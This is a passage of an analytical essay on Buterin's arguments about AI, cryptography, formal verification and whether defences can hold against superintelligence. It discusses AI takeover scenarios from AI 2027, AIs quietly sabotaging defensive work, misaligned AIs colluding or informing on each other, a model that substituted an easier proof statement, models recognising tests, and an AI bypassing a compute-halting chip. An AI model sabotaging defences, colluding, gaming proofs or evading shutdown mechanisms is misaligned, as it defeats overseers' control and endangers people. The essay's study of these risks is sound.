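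Ethereum's validators sign their votes using a second curve, BLS12-381. Buterin said that this curve was also no longer in a "comfortable security range" and that a state might be able to break it, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026). Ethereum had not yet chosen a replacement or set a deadline. Buterin's assessment is hard to reconcile with the foundation's assurance about the blockchain, unless the foundation meant only that no attack is likely soon.

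Ethereum's penalties also depend on these signatures. An attacker who had calculated an honest validator's key could use it to sign two contradictory votes. A single validator penalised for this would lose a small part of its deposit and its place in the network. But the penalty grows with the number of validators caught around the same time, and approaches the whole deposit when they make up about a third of the total. With enough keys, the attacker could finalise conflicting histories while other people lost their deposits. The cost of attacking Ethereum would then depend little on how much money validators had deposited.

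In 2016 Buterin's example was a key that an ordinary person can keep secure against a state. His warning does not withdraw that claim for wallets, which use a different curve. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026) reports that he thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely. He expects some systems to need longer keys and stronger settings, which would reduce performance. HAWK and decades of work on AES fit that expectation, but SIKE shows that a scheme can also fail all at once.

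### What would survive a wider collapse

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at a convenient time, because the world is already replacing its public-key systems and can still choose among the candidates. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he made exceptions for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which such systems rest, or that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which some calculations are easy to do and infeasible to reverse, but strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public line.

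Private communication would suffer badly in Minicrypt, but digital signatures would survive because they can be built from a hash function alone. A hash function scrambles a number in a way nobody can feasibly undo. The owner of a wallet picks a secret number, hashes it fifteen times and publishes the result. To sign the digit 6, the owner reveals the number reached after six hashes, and anyone can apply the other nine and check that the result matches the published number. A forger can turn that 6 into a 9 by hashing three more times but cannot turn it into a 5. The owner therefore also signs a checksum that falls whenever the other digits rise, so any forgery would require undoing at least one hash.

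A signature of this kind is safe for only one message, and practical schemes such as SPHINCS combine many of them, which makes signatures long. Quantum computers weaken hash functions only slightly, so a longer hash is advisable. Buterin's claim about an individual owning money could therefore still hold if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, though Assange's claim about sending a message no superpower can read would be harder to defend.

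### Software and the contest of budgets

Many attackers exploit flaws in code without attacking the underlying mathematics. Before turning to HAWK, Anthropic had found that Mythos could discover and exploit flaws in almost every program researchers gave it, including several major cryptographic libraries. The algorithms in those libraries were sound, but programmers had made mistakes implementing them.

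In *A shallow dive into formal verification* (18 May 2026), Buterin argued against pessimists who conclude that software can no longer be secure. They argue that a defender now has to spend more on AI to find flaws than an attacker spends to exploit them. They also worry that companies can no longer be sure how their AI-written programs behave. Some would give up on smart contracts, the programs that hold money on a blockchain, and others would stop publishing source code.

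If security depends on who spends more, an ordinary person will lose to a state. Buterin wrote that the whole cypherpunk ethos rests on the defender having the advantage online, where a digital castle is much easier to build than to destroy. He thinks that without this advantage, safety would have to come from very large organisations and from hunting potential attackers across the world.

Buterin thinks the danger is severe but temporary. Like Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, he argues that a program contains a finite number of flaws and that defenders can now hope to find them all. He points to a long decline in vulnerabilities, which he attributes to safer programming languages, better testing and designs that limit how far a fault can spread. He expects AI to speed all of this up.

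Defenders have some advantages, since they can search a program for flaws before releasing it and one repair can protect every user. But the argument that relies on flaws being finite works best for programs that stay small and rarely change, and Buterin himself expects AI to produce a lot of careless code, with more bugs in total.

Repairs also take time. Anthropic wrote that models already find bugs faster than people can sort, confirm and fix them. Once a fix is released, attackers can use it to find the flaw in copies that haven't been updated. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)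 reported that the signatories still saw a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that had built up over years. Several signatories sell the tools they recommend, but they may still be right about the backlog.

### Proof as a way out

Formal verification could let defenders avoid having to outspend attackers. If a proof establishes that no input can make a program pay out money without the owner's signature, an attacker gains nothing by spending more on the search for such an input.

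The proof has to be in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks each step. Buterin's examples include evm-asm, a project to write Ethereum's transaction engine directly in a processor's basic instructions. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes 30 of these instructions, because the processor handles only 64 bits at a time and has to carry between the pieces. A reviewer could easily miss a misplaced carry. The developers therefore also write a slow, readable version and prove that the two always give the same answer, so users can run the fast version and read the slow one to see what it does.

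People have been able to write machine-checked proofs for nearly sixty years, but the work was so tedious that few did. AI has changed this. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof in the Rocq language for a single project. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proves that compiled programs, the versions computers run, behave as specified (TWiT, *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter*, 2026). Writing a proof can also expose bugs. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, found that AI models often missed bugs in an ordinary review but caught them when asked to prove the code correct (Backlist, *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client*, 2026).

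Buterin expects software to divide into a small secure core and a large, unreliable edge, and does not expect anyone to verify all of it. The edge runs in sandboxes, closed-off environments where each program gets only the permissions it needs, so a faulty game could crash but not reach the user's wallet. The core controls those permissions, so a fault there endangers everything. Developers should therefore use AI to make the core smaller and safer instead of adding features. His candidates for the core include part of the operating system, Ethereum itself and eventually much of the hardware.

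This is narrower than the claim that software in general favours the defender. It also leaves a problem unsolved. Useful programs need permissions, so even an email program in a perfect sandbox can leak every email it is allowed to read.

### What proofs leave out

A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state and the parts of the system they included. Buterin describes several failures of both kinds. In 2011, researchers reported that CompCert, a formally verified program for translating C code into machine instructions, could produce a number too large for the 16 bits available to it. The developers had not specified the limit because they assumed another program would catch the error.

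In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux-ml-dsa, a library with formally verified parts, produced different keys and signatures on different computers when given the same input. On some processors, a backup routine passed the wrong values to a basic operation, and nobody had finished the proof for that part. In a related library, a malformed message could crash the program.

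None of these cases involved a computer accepting a false theorem. They are still awkward for Buterin's programme, because calling software "verified" encourages people to stop checking it. Keles, who is optimistic about the method, says the word does not fill him with confidence. AI adds another risk, since a model Buterin used once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. Somebody therefore has to read the final statement, and Buterin admits that his own example, the checksum property behind hash-based signatures, is barely readable.

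Buterin's remedy is to express the same intention in several ways and have a computer check that they agree. Ten versions of Ethereum's engine could be provably identical and still share one fatal flaw, but he thinks this is less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

Proofs about cryptographic software also depend on the mathematics beneath it. Buterin cites a theorem about Signal, the encrypted messaging service, that covers eavesdroppers who only listen. If such an eavesdropper could distinguish a conversation's key from a random number, the same method would solve a problem cryptographers believe is hard. If AI found a fast solution to that problem, the theorem would remain true, but Signal's users would lose the protection.

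### The person holding the key

A thief can avoid both the mathematics and the code by deceiving the owner. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the website that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The staff signed what looked like a routine payment, which gave the thieves control of the wallet without their having to steal a key. Several people had to sign, but they all relied on the same compromised website, so the extra signatures added little protection.

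Phishing works the same way on a smaller scale, and AI makes it easier to write a convincing message to each victim or imitate a relative's voice. Robbers can also threaten an owner or steal an unlocked phone. A valid signature looks the same whether or not the owner gave it freely, so a blockchain carries out the payment, and there is usually no bank to reverse it.

One of Buterin's remedies is social recovery, in which the owner makes everyday payments with one key and appoints guardians, such as friends, companies or other devices, who can together replace that key if it is lost or stolen. Suppose any four of seven guardians can replace the key, and a thief has a 10% chance of fooling each one independently. The thief then succeeds about once in 370 attempts. A thief who imitated the owner's voice to all seven at once would succeed more often, because the guardians' mistakes would no longer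 be independent. Social recovery also does little for an owner who is forced to pay on the spot, unless the wallet delays large payments or requires a guardian's approval for them.

Buterin's other remedy is secure hardware, a device that keeps the key inside a dedicated chip and displays each payment on its own screen. This helps only if the owner can understand what the screen shows and trust the chip. In *The Importance of Full-Stack Openness and Verifiability* (September 2025), Buterin observed that money, private messages and health data had moved onto digital infrastructure. Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he described the steps for designing a chip from open plans and argued that security needs checking down to the transistors.

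Even a chip built exactly as designed can leak a key. Its power use varies slightly with the numbers it handles, and someone who records this over hundreds of thousands of operations may be able to work out the key. Engineers can prove a chip safe against an attacker who observes a limited number of points in the circuit. But Buterin notes that some signals depend on both the old and the new value at a point, so one measurement can reveal more than that proof allows for.

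## Whether defence can hold against highly capable AI

In July 2016, five months before the proof-of-stake essay, Buterin published "Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More". X-risk, or existential risk, is the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. He thought both groups were asking how a simple, fixed system can control a clever, unpredictable one. He wrote that AI safety is about "agents with IQ 150 trying to control agents with IQ 6000", while blockchain rules with an IQ of about 5 have to control people with an IQ of 150.

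The essay relies on simple limits and redundancy rather than on a defender's advantage. For instance, programmers could prove that a system cannot take a certain action in less than seven days, which would give people time to object. Buterin noted that The DAO's money could be rescued only because its rules delayed every action. He also wanted separate teams to build overlapping parts, so that one team's mistake would not spread through the whole system. These remedies work if people can use the extra time and if separate systems fail independently, but nine years later his critics doubted both conditions.

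### A defence for every route

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and several others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional US company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI and wrongly believes the AI is safe. In the ending where the United States and China race each other, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it silently infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

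In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) did not contest the scenario's timetable, though he expects superhuman AI to arrive later. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

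Six months earlier, in *d/acc*, he had listed three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague and persuading people to trust it. He matched each to a field of defence that AI can also improve.

Buterin estimates that better air could cut the transmission of disease by a factor of 4, fast tests that prompt infected people to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. He thinks a cut of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, but for measles this is true only near the top of that range. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so after a tenfold cut they would still infect 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would spread. An engineered disease could be worse. But the attack in *AI 2027* depends on a disease reaching most of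 the world unnoticed, and sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences would make that hard for any disease.

Buterin thinks a high chance that a biological attack would partly fail might be enough to deter a highly capable AI that already has a powerful position to lose. He does not expect people to win a biological war against it. His argument resembles the one he makes about validators and their deposits, and it has a similar weakness, because deterrence works only if the survivors could still do the AI serious harm.

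Buterin accepts that a hacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many flaws, but he expects defenders to win once they have comparable tools. He argued this again in his 2026 essay on formal verification. His best argument in the reply to *AI 2027* starts from the scenario's own assumption that there will be 100 million copies of a superintelligence, each thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, they would be much less capable than the scenario supposes. This is a good reason to think such code is possible, but it does not show that the copies would write it for people.

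To counter AI persuasion, Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable. Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, is an early and much simpler example. He admits that universal adoption would be difficult within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some company employees.

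Buterin says all this depends on certain conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without answering to Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack and disable every country's defences at once, or to control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He thinks local control "could go both ways", depending on choices governments make over the next few years.

Buterin concludes that people can influence whether the leading AI is strong enough to eliminate everyone else. He still favours slowing superintelligence down, but he considers it dangerous to race China or oppose open models, because either could leave one AI far ahead with nobody able to resist it.

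### Defences built by the AI they must stop

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that building a single dominant AI should not be the only plan, that hostility to open models is risky, and that longer timelines leave more room for defence. He also expected a real takeover to be messier than the one he had described. But in his scenario, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. By 2028 the leading companies have absorbed, joined or crushed their rivals, so no friendly second-strongest AI exists to install the filters.

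Abram Demski, replying to the same post, argued that all the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If a defence would block a takeover, they could fail to invent it or build a poor version. This largely answers Buterin's charge of inconsistency, since an AI could cure cancer, which does not threaten its plans, while quietly neglecting the sensor that would detect a plague it planned to release.

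Tom Davidson thought people might catch an AI holding back on defensive work. OpenBrain's employees, who do not want to die, could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to hold back.

Kokotajlo replied that the AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting those that would work, and that people would disagree about whether this was sinister. He compared it to OpenAI, which could do much more to limit its own power, though few people treat its failure to do so as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden objected that pressure from most of civil society and the US government would change OpenAI's behaviour, and that OpenBrain's whole staff would have similar influence over its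 AIs. Kokotajlo accepted this but expected OpenBrain's leaders to trust their AI.

### Whether rival AIs would keep one another in check

Kokotajlo thinks a friendly AI that was six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects the work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Davidson answered that both a takeover and the defences against it would take years of physical construction, so six months might not matter much.

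Demski doubted that even thousands of companies would help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. This similarity is a serious problem for the redundancy that Buterin recommended in 2016. Suppose each of five AIs has a 30% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The chance that all five are misaligned is about 0.24% if the chances are independent, but 30% if one shared cause determines whether they are all misaligned.

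Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson replied that one of them could do better by informing on the rest, and that courts can enforce people's offers to an AI but not deals among AIs planning a coup. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought a superintelligence would break any deal once people were no longer useful to it. Davidson's argument is more convincing for AIs that still depend on human institutions than for AIs that could do without them.

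Buterin himself had doubted that rivals would stay evenly matched. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a world of many AIs fits everything people have learned from political theory about balancing power, but could easily be unstable. The ratio between AIs stays the same if they all grow exponentially, but the leader pulls away if growth is faster than exponential.

For example, suppose an AI's growth rate is proportional to its ability x, so that dx/dt = x², and one AI starts at 1.1 while another starts at 1. When the follower reaches 10, the leader has reached 110 and is eleven times as capable. Under ordinary exponential growth, the lead would still be 10%. Buterin's worst case was a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery, that let one AI find all the other improvements before anyone else. His 2025 argument depends on the second-strongest AI staying close, though he had earlier given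 a good reason why it might not.

### One try, and perhaps little time

Demski also argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that Buterin or the scenario's writers could think of. A commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI that designs a virus and then supplies filters that stop every other virus. Buterin's best response is to favour general protections, such as clean air and secure code, that work against many plans. He admits that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but he doubts that either could give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

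The objection is hard to test, because someone could raise it against any set of defences, however good. Kokotajlo's more concrete point is that France might protect its power grid from superhuman hackers and still lose to the robot armies that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China. He prefers prevention where it is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy, whatever else people do.

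In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin described a pattern in which one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, as happened with smog and the ozone layer. Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that people had years to notice those problems and survived to fix them, but that a hostile superintelligence might allow only one try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid had not led to large investments in defence or an end to risky virus research. Cryptography is a counterexample, since NIST adopted post-quantum standards before anyone was known to have a quantum computer that could break the old ones. But in that case experts knew exactly what to prepare for from a published algorithm.

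Buterin wrote in *d/acc* that the most compelling criticism he had heard was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people must slow the dangerous work as well as build good defences. In 2024 he had spread his own timeline estimates across five, fifty and five hundred years.

The short estimates have since become harder to dismiss. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026, though the blog's author, Alexander, helped write the scenario. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, observed that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, in 2026. Such progress also speeds up defensive research, but it does less to speed up installing air filters in schools.

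### Liability and a brake on computing

In the 2025 essay *d/acc*, Buterin offered two ways to slow the danger. The first was legal liability for AI's users, its developers, and companies that offer it as a service. He preferred to hold users liable, because they decide what an AI does. He also suggested holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security.

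Zvi (2025), in *AI #99*, thought such liability could punish the owner of a hacked computer instead of whoever released the AI, and make it very risky to connect anything to the internet. He also called Buterin's idea of a "tax" on control backwards, since it would make developers who keep control of a model owe society more than those who release it. Liability would at least push owners to buy insurance, and insurers to demand better security, before any disaster. But it cannot deter an AI company from risking an outcome after which no lawsuit would be possible. Buterin also concedes that it does little about armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of catastrophe.

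If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a chip that lets it run only with three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would cover all of this hardware, so nobody could authorise one owner's machines and shut down the rest.

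This is a surprising proposal from someone who distrusts central control. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI computing by refusing to sign, and could use the threat of refusal as leverage. But it could not keep its own machines running while shutting down a rival's. Buterin contrasts this with the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. A mechanism that stops everyone equally is compatible with d/acc, provided the three bodies are really independent of one another.

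The brake would also directly use the defender's advantage Buterin described in 2016, since an AI trying to keep running would have to forge or extort three signatures. The AI could instead try to bypass the chip or use older hardware without one, so most of the world's AI hardware would need the chip before an emergency began.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do about five years earlier. The measures would allow time to build defences. Zvi supports d/acc on almost every margin but thinks Buterin is too averse to central authority for the approach to solve the largest problems.

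In November 2026 Buterin and Alexander disagreed about what to do if no such brake exists. Alexander defended "plan C", in which the more safety-minded companies build powerful AI as far ahead of others as they can, then use the lead to make it safe. Buterin replied that this amounts to the same thing as openly seeking national dominance, because both plans assume that the good side should build powerful AI first. Alexander answered that he would prefer a pause by everyone, including governments, or, failing that, by the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

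According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin's alternatives include wider access to open models and splitting up a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now propose, according to Lawfare, that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to prevent a race. Both camps therefore want to slow down, and differ mainly over whether a trusted leader or a balance of power would be safer if slowing down fails.

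### What happens when both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, extra investment helps the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a lot.

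Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is 10 × p × (1 − p). This is 0.9 when p is 10%, rises to 2.5 at 50%, and falls to 0.1 at 99%. As both sides' tools improve, the program becomes more dangerous at first and then much safer, which fits Buterin's view that AI hacking is a severe but temporary problem.

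The result changes if one side is ahead. If an attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender finds half, the attacker can expect about five usable ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that even if high investment would make organisations safe, those that are slow to improve their security benefit little unless they invest.

Defences can also lose value as attackers improve. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of attacking AI increases insecurity with how much one more unit of defensive AI reduces it. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. Once both sides have invested, the attacker's AI makes existing defences less effective. This adds an "erosion premium" to the ratio, which grows with the amount of defence already in place. An AI that sabotages the defences it is supposed to build would be an extreme case of this erosion.

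Biology may not follow the pattern of software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a capable model of proteins might not find cures for toxins designed by a somewhat weaker model. That would weaken Buterin's case, which relies on the second-strongest AI to protect people from the strongest, as well as the hope that a trustworthy leader in AI could protect the world from everybody else.

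*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) supports the one-try objection. Attackers and defenders both improve over time in its model, but the attacker's advantage in causing irreversible, system-wide losses compounds, and only measures taken in advance reduce those losses. The model concerns finance, so it provides little evidence about how likely an AI takeover is.

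*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term "offence-defence balance" for many different things, including the cost of attacks and the damage they do. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is less useful than finding ways to push it towards defence. Buterin would probably agree, but his critics ask whether people could push it far enough in time.

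### Observations that would separate the two sides

The gap between the best AI and its nearest rivals is the easiest evidence to track. Buterin's case becomes stronger if several independent developers stay within a few months of one another while AI takes over more of the research, and Kokotajlo's becomes stronger if the leader pulls away or the companies merge.

Researchers could also test whether AIs from different companies would report one another's sabotage. They could instruct one company's model to sabotage a defensive project, then ask another company's model to review the work and give it an incentive to stay silent. The results would support Davidson if the reviewer often reported the sabotage, and Finnveden if it often colluded. Researchers could run a similar test with Davidson's two lists of defensive projects, especially if experts checked whether the AI did worse on projects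 that would restrict AI than on equally difficult ones that would not.

Researchers could also test Buterin's claim about persuasion by having volunteers talk to a highly persuasive AI, either alone or with help from a weaker one. For his claim to hold, the helper must remain useful when it is somewhat less capable than the persuader. If even a small gap makes it useless, a personal AI will not protect anyone from the strongest model.

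Buterin predicts that each new generation of models will find fewer serious flaws in small, critical programs, until new models find almost none. If new models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, defenders will not have reached the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

Yudkowsky objects that people will not install defences until after a disaster. Researchers could test this before superintelligence exists by counting the public buildings with clean air and the cities with sensors for unknown pathogens. Tests of AI behaviour are harder to interpret. Collusion or sabotage by a model would support the critics, but good behaviour may not count against them, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.
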